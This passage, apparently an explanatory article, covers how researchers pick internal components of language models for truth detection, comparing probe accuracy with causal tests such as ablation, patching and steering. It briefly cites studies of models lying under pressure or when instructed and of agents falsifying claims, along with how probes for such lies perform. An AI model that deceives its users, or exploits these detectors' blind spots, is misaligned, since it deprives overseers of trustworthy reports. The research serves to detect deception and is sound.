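# Correlational and causal evidence in selecting model components for truth detection

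## What does it mean to select a component for truth detection?

In research on large language models, truth detection is the attempt to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is right. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with access to the model can record. Some activations differ systematically between true and false text. Selecting a component for truth detection means looking for the parts of the model where this difference is clearest and building a detector on them. A component can be any distinct part of the internal activity, whether a physical piece of the network or a direction that spans many pieces.

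*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of this work by giving a reason to examine a model's internals as well as its output. The paper tested LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier using the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model generated true answers. This gap is not a clean measure of hidden knowledge, because classifying answers is easier than generating them, and random guessing would classify about half correctly. Still, it suggested that the activations held information that the output did not show.

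### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers built to one design. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of some thousands of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer ℓ as

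h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector once the attention part has made its addition. The vector at any depth is therefore the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers have added so far. That is why it makes sense to speak of one component's contribution: it is a term in a sum.

The attention part is a sum of the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of the word "bank", which might mean a financial institution until nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" show that it means the side of a river. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, handles each token position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, whose entries are the MLP's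 neurons, passes each entry through a nonlinear function and compresses the result.

Neurons are easy to list, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers work with directions instead. A direction is a vector v with as many entries as the activation vector h, and the dot product v · h gives the strength of the activation along it. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to find useful ones. They can use labelled data or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to reconstruct the activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Each entry in that list, together with its corresponding direction, is called an SAE feature. SAE training uses no truth labels, so researchers must then determine which features, if any, relate to truth.

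### Probes and their scores

The standard instrument for finding truth-related activity is the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. For an activation x it computes

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as the probability that the example is true. Training adjusts the weights θ and the offset b until the output is near 1 for true examples and near 0 for false ones. It does not change the language model. The vector θ is the probe direction.

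A cheaper alternative needs no training. One averages the activations over the true examples, averages them over the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

This is the difference-in-means direction, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls mass-mean. The paper points out that it can differ from the trained probe direction even on ideal data. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first, falsehood subtracts 1 from it, and an unrelated property such as sentence length adds a varying amount s to both. A true sentence then gives (1 + s, s) and a false one (−1 + s, s). The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the number that truth changes. A classifier does better by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels s and leaves 1 or −1, so its direction is (1, −1). That direction is better for telling true from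 false, but (2, 0) is better for changing what the model has encoded about truth while leaving sentence length alone.

A detector's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector separates the classes but tends to score false statements above true ones.

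A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception in AI agents, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases of falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%.

### The usual recipe

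Li and colleagues' procedure for choosing attention heads shows how selection generally goes. They began with labelled examples: TruthfulQA's 817 questions come with ready-made true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a separate probe on four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Then they ranked the heads by that accuracy and kept the top K, with K a number to be tuned. (They went on to push the activations of the chosen heads towards "true" while the model was answering, which is the intervention in the paper's title.)

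Many heads scored near 50%, no better than chance. The best, the 18th head in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and the best of so many will score well partly by luck, but luck alone can't explain 83.3%. With roughly 1,200 test pairs, and assuming the pairs are independent, the best of 1,024 heads performing at chance would score about 55%.

Later work follows the same outline but varies the steps. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) again fits one linear probe to each head's output, to find what it calls "truthful heads". *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single classifier to measurements from all heads at once, with a penalty that drives most of the weights to exactly zero, and treats the heads with nonzero weights as the important ones. These heads matter to the classifier, but the procedure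 doesn't check whether they matter to the language model. For SAE features, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) includes a ranking by how closely each feature's direction aligns with that of an existing truth probe.

The top-ranked component may perform little better than one chosen at random. *HalluTracer* (2026) ranked the heads within each layer by AUROC and compared the top-ranked head with one drawn at random. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the random head came within 0.7 percentage points of the top one. The heads' probe outputs were also strongly correlated, at 0.65 or more on average in each of the three models reported. In such cases, the selected head is one of many near-duplicates, and its top rank is little evidence that it has a special role.

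### Statement truth, answer correctness and honesty

The selection procedure finds components that correlate with the label, so the choice of label matters. Papers on "truth" in language models use at least three. Statement truth is whether a sentence is true, regardless of who wrote it, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false even if a person wrote it. Answer correctness is whether the model's own reply to a question is correct. Honesty is whether the model's output matches what it internally treats as true. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, while an honest one asserts what it treats as true, even when it is mistaken.

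Labels for what is true and labels for what people would say agree in easy cases, so they are easy to confuse. They can differ on questions like the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people would guess Sydney.

| Situation | Statement truth | Answer correctness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains "Sydney is the capital"; the model treats Canberra as the capital and replies that the sentence is false | false (the sentence in the prompt) | correct | honest |
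| The model treats Canberra as the capital, has instructions to lie, and answers "Sydney" | false | incorrect | dishonest |
| The model treats Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney" | false | incorrect | honest |
| The model treats Sydney as the capital, has instructions to lie, and answers "Canberra" | true | correct | dishonest |

A probe trained only to distinguish cases like the one in the second row from ordinary correct answers could be detecting any of the three properties, or the instruction to lie.

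Honesty is the hardest label to assign because it requires deciding what the model "believes". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt presses it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is a statement that conflicts with this belief and is meant to be accepted as true. By these measures, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training across 27 models (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

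Researchers disagree about how to classify false statements that a model makes because it was instructed to. Marks and Tegmark treat "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt" as a case of compliance, and set it aside along with deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would maintain as its default assistant self, even when the prompt has told it to play a flat-earther. Their reason is safety, since the user receives the same falsehood either way. The same output can therefore have opposite honesty labels in two datasets.

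Even the distinction between statement truth and answer correctness is blurry in practice. Li and colleagues trained their probes on answers supplied with the benchmark rather than answers LLaMA generated. Strictly speaking, the selected heads separate true from false answers in the model's input. Extending this to answers the model generates assumes that the heads separate those too.

### What a high score is taken to show

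A component's high score is direct evidence only that it predicts the label. People tend to also infer that the model uses the component in producing its answer, and that the component carries truth rather than something correlated with truth. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Evidence that a component predicts truth comes from its performance on examples not used in training or selection, compared with a sensible baseline. The baseline matters because probes have extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, in studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

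A probe cannot show whether the model uses the component, however accurate the probe is. According to Belinkov, this is because the probe and the model are not connected after the activations have been recorded. The model was trained earlier for another purpose, and the probe's success does not depend on what the later layers do. In an extreme case from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even though it was random noise with no bearing on the model's task.

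Testing whether a model uses a component requires intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how far the output shifts toward that of the first run. Steering adds a scaled vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place these methods on the second rung of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one above correlation, and argue that evidence from a lower rung does not support claims on a higher one. For example, if the activations in some layer predict that a model will refuse a request, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer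 but not that the layer produces it, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

A component that separates true statements from false ones may be tracking something that only correlates with truth, such as probability. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns it. The correlation was 0.85 for plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A component that tracked only probability would therefore look like a good truth detector on the plain statements and tend to get the negated ones backwards. Ruling out each alternative to truth requires a dataset in which the two differ. Von Klinski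 and colleagues test for likelihood, agreement with the beliefs of a role the model is playing, and compliance with instructions, but the list of possible alternatives has no natural end. Marks and Tegmark concede, for example, that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Intervening on a component can show that it influences a model's answers, but not that it represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from nonfactual text, labelled only by whether its final token was likely or unlikely. Adding or subtracting that direction still shifted the model's answers about whether statements were true. Conversely, a component may track truth on every dataset tried so far even though later layers don't use it.

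## Why can a component predict truth without affecting the model's answer?

The model below is small enough to write out in full. It uses invented numbers to illustrate how a component can track truth without affecting the model's answer.

Suppose a model judges statements, half of them true and half false. Two coordinates of its final activation vector, u and v, are each +1 or −1, where +1 indicates "true" and −1 indicates "false". Coordinate u is correct for 90% of statements and v for 98%, and their errors are independent. The model answers "true" if u is positive, "false" if u is negative, and by coin toss if u is zero. Coordinate v has no effect on its answers, which are right 90% of the time.

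Coordinate v ranks above u by probe accuracy. A probe given both coordinates scores 98%, the same as v alone. Its best weights are the log-odds, ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2 for u and ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.9 for v, so the probe follows v whenever the two disagree. Interventions reverse the ranking. Setting u to zero makes the model guess at random, which lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%, while setting v to zero changes no answer.

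Another coordinate, w, encodes the topic, with +1 for geography and −1 for medicine. In the selection data, nearly all the geography statements happen to be true and nearly all the medical ones false, so w matches the truth value of 95% of the statements. In balanced data, where each topic has as many true statements as false ones, it matches 50%.

| Coordinate | Matches truth, selection data | Matches truth, balanced data | Model's accuracy with the coordinate set to zero |
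|---|---|---|---|
| u (the model reads it) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| v (nothing reads it) | 98% | 98% | 90% |
| w (topic; nothing reads it) | 95% | 50% | 90% |

The only coordinate the model uses ranks last as a predictor of truth on the selection data. Balanced data would show that w, like the likelihood of a statement in real truth probes, does not track truth in general. It would not rule out v, which does track truth, so only an intervention can show that v doesn't affect the model's answer.

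### Routes to prediction without use

Real networks can acquire components like v in several ways. In the simplest case, the activations contain information that nothing later in the network needs. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* created this situation deliberately by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe on the simplest of these models still distinguished past from present tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same kind of model started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy was about 60%.

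A model can also fail to use information that the task needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. On trials where it chose the wrong word from the list of candidates, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. The model computes its output from that layer, so if a probe extracts more information about the right word than the output holds, the model must be leaving some of it unused. Similarly, v in the toy model is right on 98% of the statements that the model gets wrong. The argument shows only that some information goes unused, not that the particular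 direction the probe found has no effect on the model's answer.

A component can also predict the model's answer without affecting it if the two share a common cause. In the toy model, the truth of the statement influences both v and the model's answer, so they match on 88.4% of statements (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02). Predicting the model's answer is therefore no better evidence that the model uses a component than predicting the truth. The refusal example from Joshi and colleagues also involves a common cause.

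A component may also contain information about an answer the model has already determined. Suppose the toy model computes its answer and then copies it into a spare coordinate. The copy always matches the answer, but changing the copy has no effect on the answer.

Finally, many probe directions can fit the data equally well. If a coordinate u′ duplicates u exactly and the model uses only u, a probe scores 90% with all its weight on u, all of it on u′, or any split between them. Methods that keep only a few neurons have the same problem when the activations of a group of neurons rise and fall together.

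The best-fitting probe can even miss what the model uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes that predict a person's birth year from Llama-2-7B's activations at the person's name. For someone born in the 1920s, for example, they then replaced the activation's value along the probe direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The probe fitted by ordinary least squares had the lowest error on its data (0.067, against 0.251 for a probe with a penalty on large weights), but swapping values along its direction did not bring the prediction any closer to the target. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the squared error between the prediction and the target.

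The explanation is a short formula. Along each principal axis of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the target, σ² is the variance of the activation along that axis, n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. Take one axis with covariance 1 and variance 1, and another with an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. With no penalty, the weights are 1 and 10, so the near-silent axis dominates. With λ/n = 1 they are 0.5 and 0.001.

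Testing on held-out data revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe in Llama, where its error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalised probe. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe remained about ten times more accurate on held-out data, even though intervening with it had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty value that made the intervention work, so a penalty alone doesn't guarantee a direction that the model uses. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas most truth probes are yes-or-no classifiers.

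### What a probe can learn by itself

All these explanations assume that the activations contain the information in a form that reveals something about the model. A powerful enough probe can succeed without this by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from its own learning.

They used ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Testing on separate sentences doesn't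 prevent this, since the same words turn up again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. The control also changes which component looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

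*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real language, a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task its tag never varies, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. A poor score on the control task therefore shows that a probe memorises badly, not necessarily that its success on the real task comes from the representation.

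Most truth probes are linear, which makes memorisation less of a worry, but the 71.2% shows that even a linear probe can memorise a good deal. For example, if "Paris" appears mainly in true statements in both the training and test data, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the word. Even a perfectly selective probe would leave open whether the model uses the information it finds. In the toy model, for instance, a probe can predict truth from v without memorising anything.

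### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, by deleting that property. Their model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations in BERT's last layer, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

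BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. It was this high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
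| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the last two rows, a probe could tell where phrases start and end with 83–85% accuracy, well above guessing, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing coarse part of speech took 22 rounds, so many other directions that predicted it could still be found after the first classifier's directions were gone.

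Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy across the six properties had almost no correlation with importance to the task (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence because six properties are very few, and raw accuracy overstates how well a probe detects a property like named entities, where guessing already scores 86%. If each probe is measured by its gain over guessing, the same table gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the model's loss of accuracy. That figure is also flawed, because the properties with the largest gains also had the most directions removed. The evidence that a model need not use a property just because a probe can predict it therefore comes from the phrase boundaries, not from the correlation.

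Even this result applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase boundaries from that layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than the random control did. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and use them little by the last.

The removal method was itself imprecise. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six tests. For grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so these results gave no evidence that the properties themselves mattered. They then tried a method close to the difference in means. It takes one direction per label, from the average of that label's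 examples to the average of the rest. For grammatical relations, this removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. BERT therefore does use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop to 7.1% suggested. The data for phrase boundaries were not available, so they could not check that finding, which matters most here.

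Both methods remove only the information a linear classifier can find, so a property may matter even if performance doesn't drop after its removal. They may also remove correlated properties, so a drop can overstate the property's importance.

### Readable but inert, and the reverse

Selecting components by probe accuracy can miss some that the model uses, because their scores are too low. A researcher who selects generously can later discard high-scoring components that the model doesn't use, but can't recover the ones left out. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both unused components with high scores and used components with low scores in one network.

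The network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. An additional token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from CLS. Huang and Chang trained the network to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They then used activation patching on pairs of images that were identical except that one had two objects, A and B, and the other had only A. Object A looks the same in both images, but moving its activation from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2. The token for A evidently carried information about the whole image.

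Linear probes mostly failed to show where patching changed the answer. Patching the object tokens changed the answer in the middle layers, where the probes could not read the total count precisely from them. In the final layers, the probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. The count could be read from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

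Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still collecting information from the object tokens in the middle layers but has stopped by the final layers. If so, a probe can read the count from the final-layer object tokens even though the model no longer uses it there. Probe-based selection would keep those tokens and discard the middle-layer ones that the model was using.

The second half of the dissociation is less secure than the first. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten possibilities, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2, which requires less precise information. In images with more objects, patching moved the answer in the right direction but often failed to restore the full count. "Weakly readable" here also means weakly readable by a linear probe, whereas patching replaces the entire activation, including anything encoded in a form that such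 a probe can't read.

Information can be readable in a language model without affecting its answer. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a probe can read signs of the correct option in a multiple-choice question at the end of the list of options, but patching along the probe's directions controls the answer only just before the model outputs it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many task variables, but ablating the probe directions had effects comparable to those of random controls.

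The gap between prediction and steering varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that encode an item's category, such as the country a city is in. In Qwen3 14B, these directions identified the category with 58–90% accuracy across five subject areas, but steering with them changed the model's answer as intended in only 12–55% of cases. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the ranges were 69–96% and 14–75%. Random directions of the same size almost never worked in a third model, so the steering effects are real, though uneven.

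Better probes may also be more likely to find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions that predict whether a model will give in and change its answer. Ablating directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although even the weaker one was a statistically significant predictor. Ablating a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from three models provide at most a hint, but they suggest that some disappointing interventions start from poor probes.

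### Readable before causal

Measurements taken during training show that a high score also doesn't establish that a component affects the model's answer. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. Xun tested six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, on four kinds of task. For each combination, Xun measured how well a probe could read the target variable, how well the model's output separated right from wrong answers, and whether steering along the probe direction improved the output more than steering by the same amount along random directions.

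The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The model's own answers took far longer to improve. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524, barely better than guessing, to 0.909 at the end of training. Steering had no effect distinguishable from that of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step. It made the answers worse in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved them only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the improvement was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside Xun's null range by chance, so this one improvement is weak evidence that steering works.

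The probe scored near-perfectly on a model that had barely begun training and still answered at chance, which suggests that the probe was reading something close to the surface of the prompt. The variable was available long before the model could use it. The study doesn't show a causal effect emerging later, because steering along the probe direction was still ineffective at the last checkpoint. The largest models were answering fairly well by then, so they must have been using some internal information that steering did not supply. Emneby and colleagues' birth-year result shows that steering along one direction can fail where another direction, for the same quantity in the same layer, succeeds.

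Xun fixed the analysis in advance, and the results were indeterminate for both main hypotheses, which concerned how the onset of control shifts with model size and with training time. A repeat on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence in the same direction. Where the intervention had no effect, changing its strength made no difference, which counts against the explanation that it was too weak. However, the intervention was the simplest available, adding a single vector at a single layer.

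## What do ablation, activation patching and steering each show?

If an intervention changes nothing, like most of Xun's, the model may not use the component, or the intervention may just have been a poor test of it. A changed answer may mean that the model responded to a different signal about truth, or that the intervention damaged the model. Whether an experiment can distinguish these cases depends on how the intervention alters the activations and what the experimenter measures afterwards.

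The usual measure is the margin,

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer),

where a logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure most, because a component typically adds a fixed amount to it. Probabilities behave less evenly. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that work against the correct answer.

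### Ablation

If ablation replaces a component's contribution c with r, the residual vector h becomes

h′ = h − c + r.

Zero ablation sets r to 0, mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, and resample ablation takes it from another input. To ablate a direction v of length 1, one projects it out:

h′ = h − (v · h)v.

This sets the activation along v to zero and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. In all these versions, a drop in the margin is evidence that the component is necessary for the model to answer as it does.

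The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the original activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 11 on true statements and 9 on false ones, and later layers treat higher values as evidence of truth. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 10, which removes the information. Zero ablation sets it to 0, far below its value on any false statement, so later layers receive an extreme "false" signal and the model may call every statement false. In that case, an experimenter would conclude that the neuron is essential after testing only true statements, but useless after testing only false ones. Resampling sets the neuron to 11 or 9, which both occur naturally, but in balanced data half the draws leave the activation unchanged.

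*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it produces activations unlike those the model normally has. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, bases its evaluations on values that the component takes on real inputs. Projecting out a direction has the same fault as zero ablation if the activations along it are centred far from zero. Restoring the mean along that direction fixes this: h′ = h − (v · h − v · μ)v, where μ is the mean activation.

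Even with a good replacement, a null result from ablation is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a component. Suppose the margin is u₁ + u₂, and both are 1 on some statement. Deleting u₁ lowers the margin from 2 to 1 but does not flip the answer, so an experimenter who counted only flipped answers would see no effect. If the margin is instead twice the larger of the two, deleting u₁ doesn't change the margin at all. The model uses u₁ in both cases, so the null result shows only that it can give the same answer without u₁. This matters in practice for truth detection because the attention heads in *HalluTracer* were often near-duplicates of one another.

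### Apparent self-repair

Redundancy can also appear only after a component is ablated. The standard example is the indirect object task, in which a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablated them, other heads took over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which the compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation would then show only about 30% of the component's original contribution.

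*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) bases a search method on this problem. The method removes the known heads, measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, and ranks the remaining heads by how much their effects have grown. In the example with the larger of u₁ and u₂, deleting u₁ raises the effect of deleting u₂ from 0 to 2. On the indirect object task, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier work had documented.

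*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that some later components already oppose the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair but is not a reaction to damage.

They tested this by varying the signal gradually. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, such that the component's activation was a on the statement and a′ on the partner. They set the activation to

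a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

The dose λ is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation. Any ablation corresponds to some dose, though usually not one the experimenter chose. For the neuron with values 11 and 9, zero ablation gives a dose of −10 on true statements and +10 on false ones, well outside the natural range.

In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two "core" neurons that strongly affected True/False verdicts. Swapping their activations with the partner's removed 53–57% of the total margin. The researchers then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the margin at each dose. If these were backups that switched on after a failure, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of them changed significantly with the dose, roughly along a straight line:

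E(λ) = own + γλ.

Fifty-two components had a negative γ, meaning they opposed the core's signal, and the paper calls these counterweights. The other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

This changes how to interpret the drop in the margin. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the margin directly and causes a counterweight to subtract 1.5. Ablating the neuron lowers the margin by 2.5, which accurately measures its total effect but understates its direct contribution. The difference arises because the counterweight stops subtracting 1.5, not because another component repairs the damage. However, this evidence comes from one task with one-word answers, and from components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth or falsity. On the indirect object task, seven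 of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all as counterweights. The other three did not, so some backups may work differently.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation between runs:

a(target) ← a(source).

A typical experiment has a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, a corrupted run on an altered input, and a patched run, which is the corrupted run with one clean activation copied in. The normalised recovery is

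R = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted)).

Suppose the clean margin is 3, the corrupted margin is −2 and the patched margin is 0.5. The recovery is (0.5 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the difference. Measured by accuracy, the patch would be a complete success because the margin is now positive. A patched margin of −0.1 would be a complete failure by the same measure, even though the recovery is 0.38.

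A patch can also increase recovery by damaging the model. If it disrupts the model so badly that the model no longer prefers either answer, the margin is 0 and the recovery is 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen because the corrupted run starts with a strong preference for the wrong answer, and anything that flattens the model's predictions weakens that preference. They recommend checking each answer's score separately.

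Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
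| C needs both A and B | no change | the answer breaks |
| C needs only one of them | the answer returns | no change |

Calling a component "sufficient" can overstate its role. A late component in the clean run has already received the results of all the earlier ones, so patching it alone can restore the answer. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual vector at the last layer and token always gives a recovery of 1 because the model computes its answer from that vector, so the result doesn't show where the model judged the statement.

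Activation patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If the original input is "The Colosseum is in", patching from the altered input "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that store the language. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the altered input largely defines the task being studied.

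Patching from "Paris is in France" into "Paris is in Japan" does not isolate truth. The sentences have the same city and grammar, but they differ in country and likelihood as well as truth, so an activation that stored only the word "France" could completely restore the answer "true". Patching from "Rome is in Italy" into "Paris is in Japan" is a better test. If the activation carries the country, the patch in effect changes the sentence to "Paris is in Italy" and the answer should stay "false", whereas an activation that carries a verdict should change the answer to "true". These sentences still differ in likelihood, so ruling out likelihood requires other sentences, such as Marks and Tegmark's negated statements.

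### When patching a direction creates the effect

Researchers can also patch along a single direction v of length 1:

h′(target) = h(target) + (v · h(source) − v · h(target))v.

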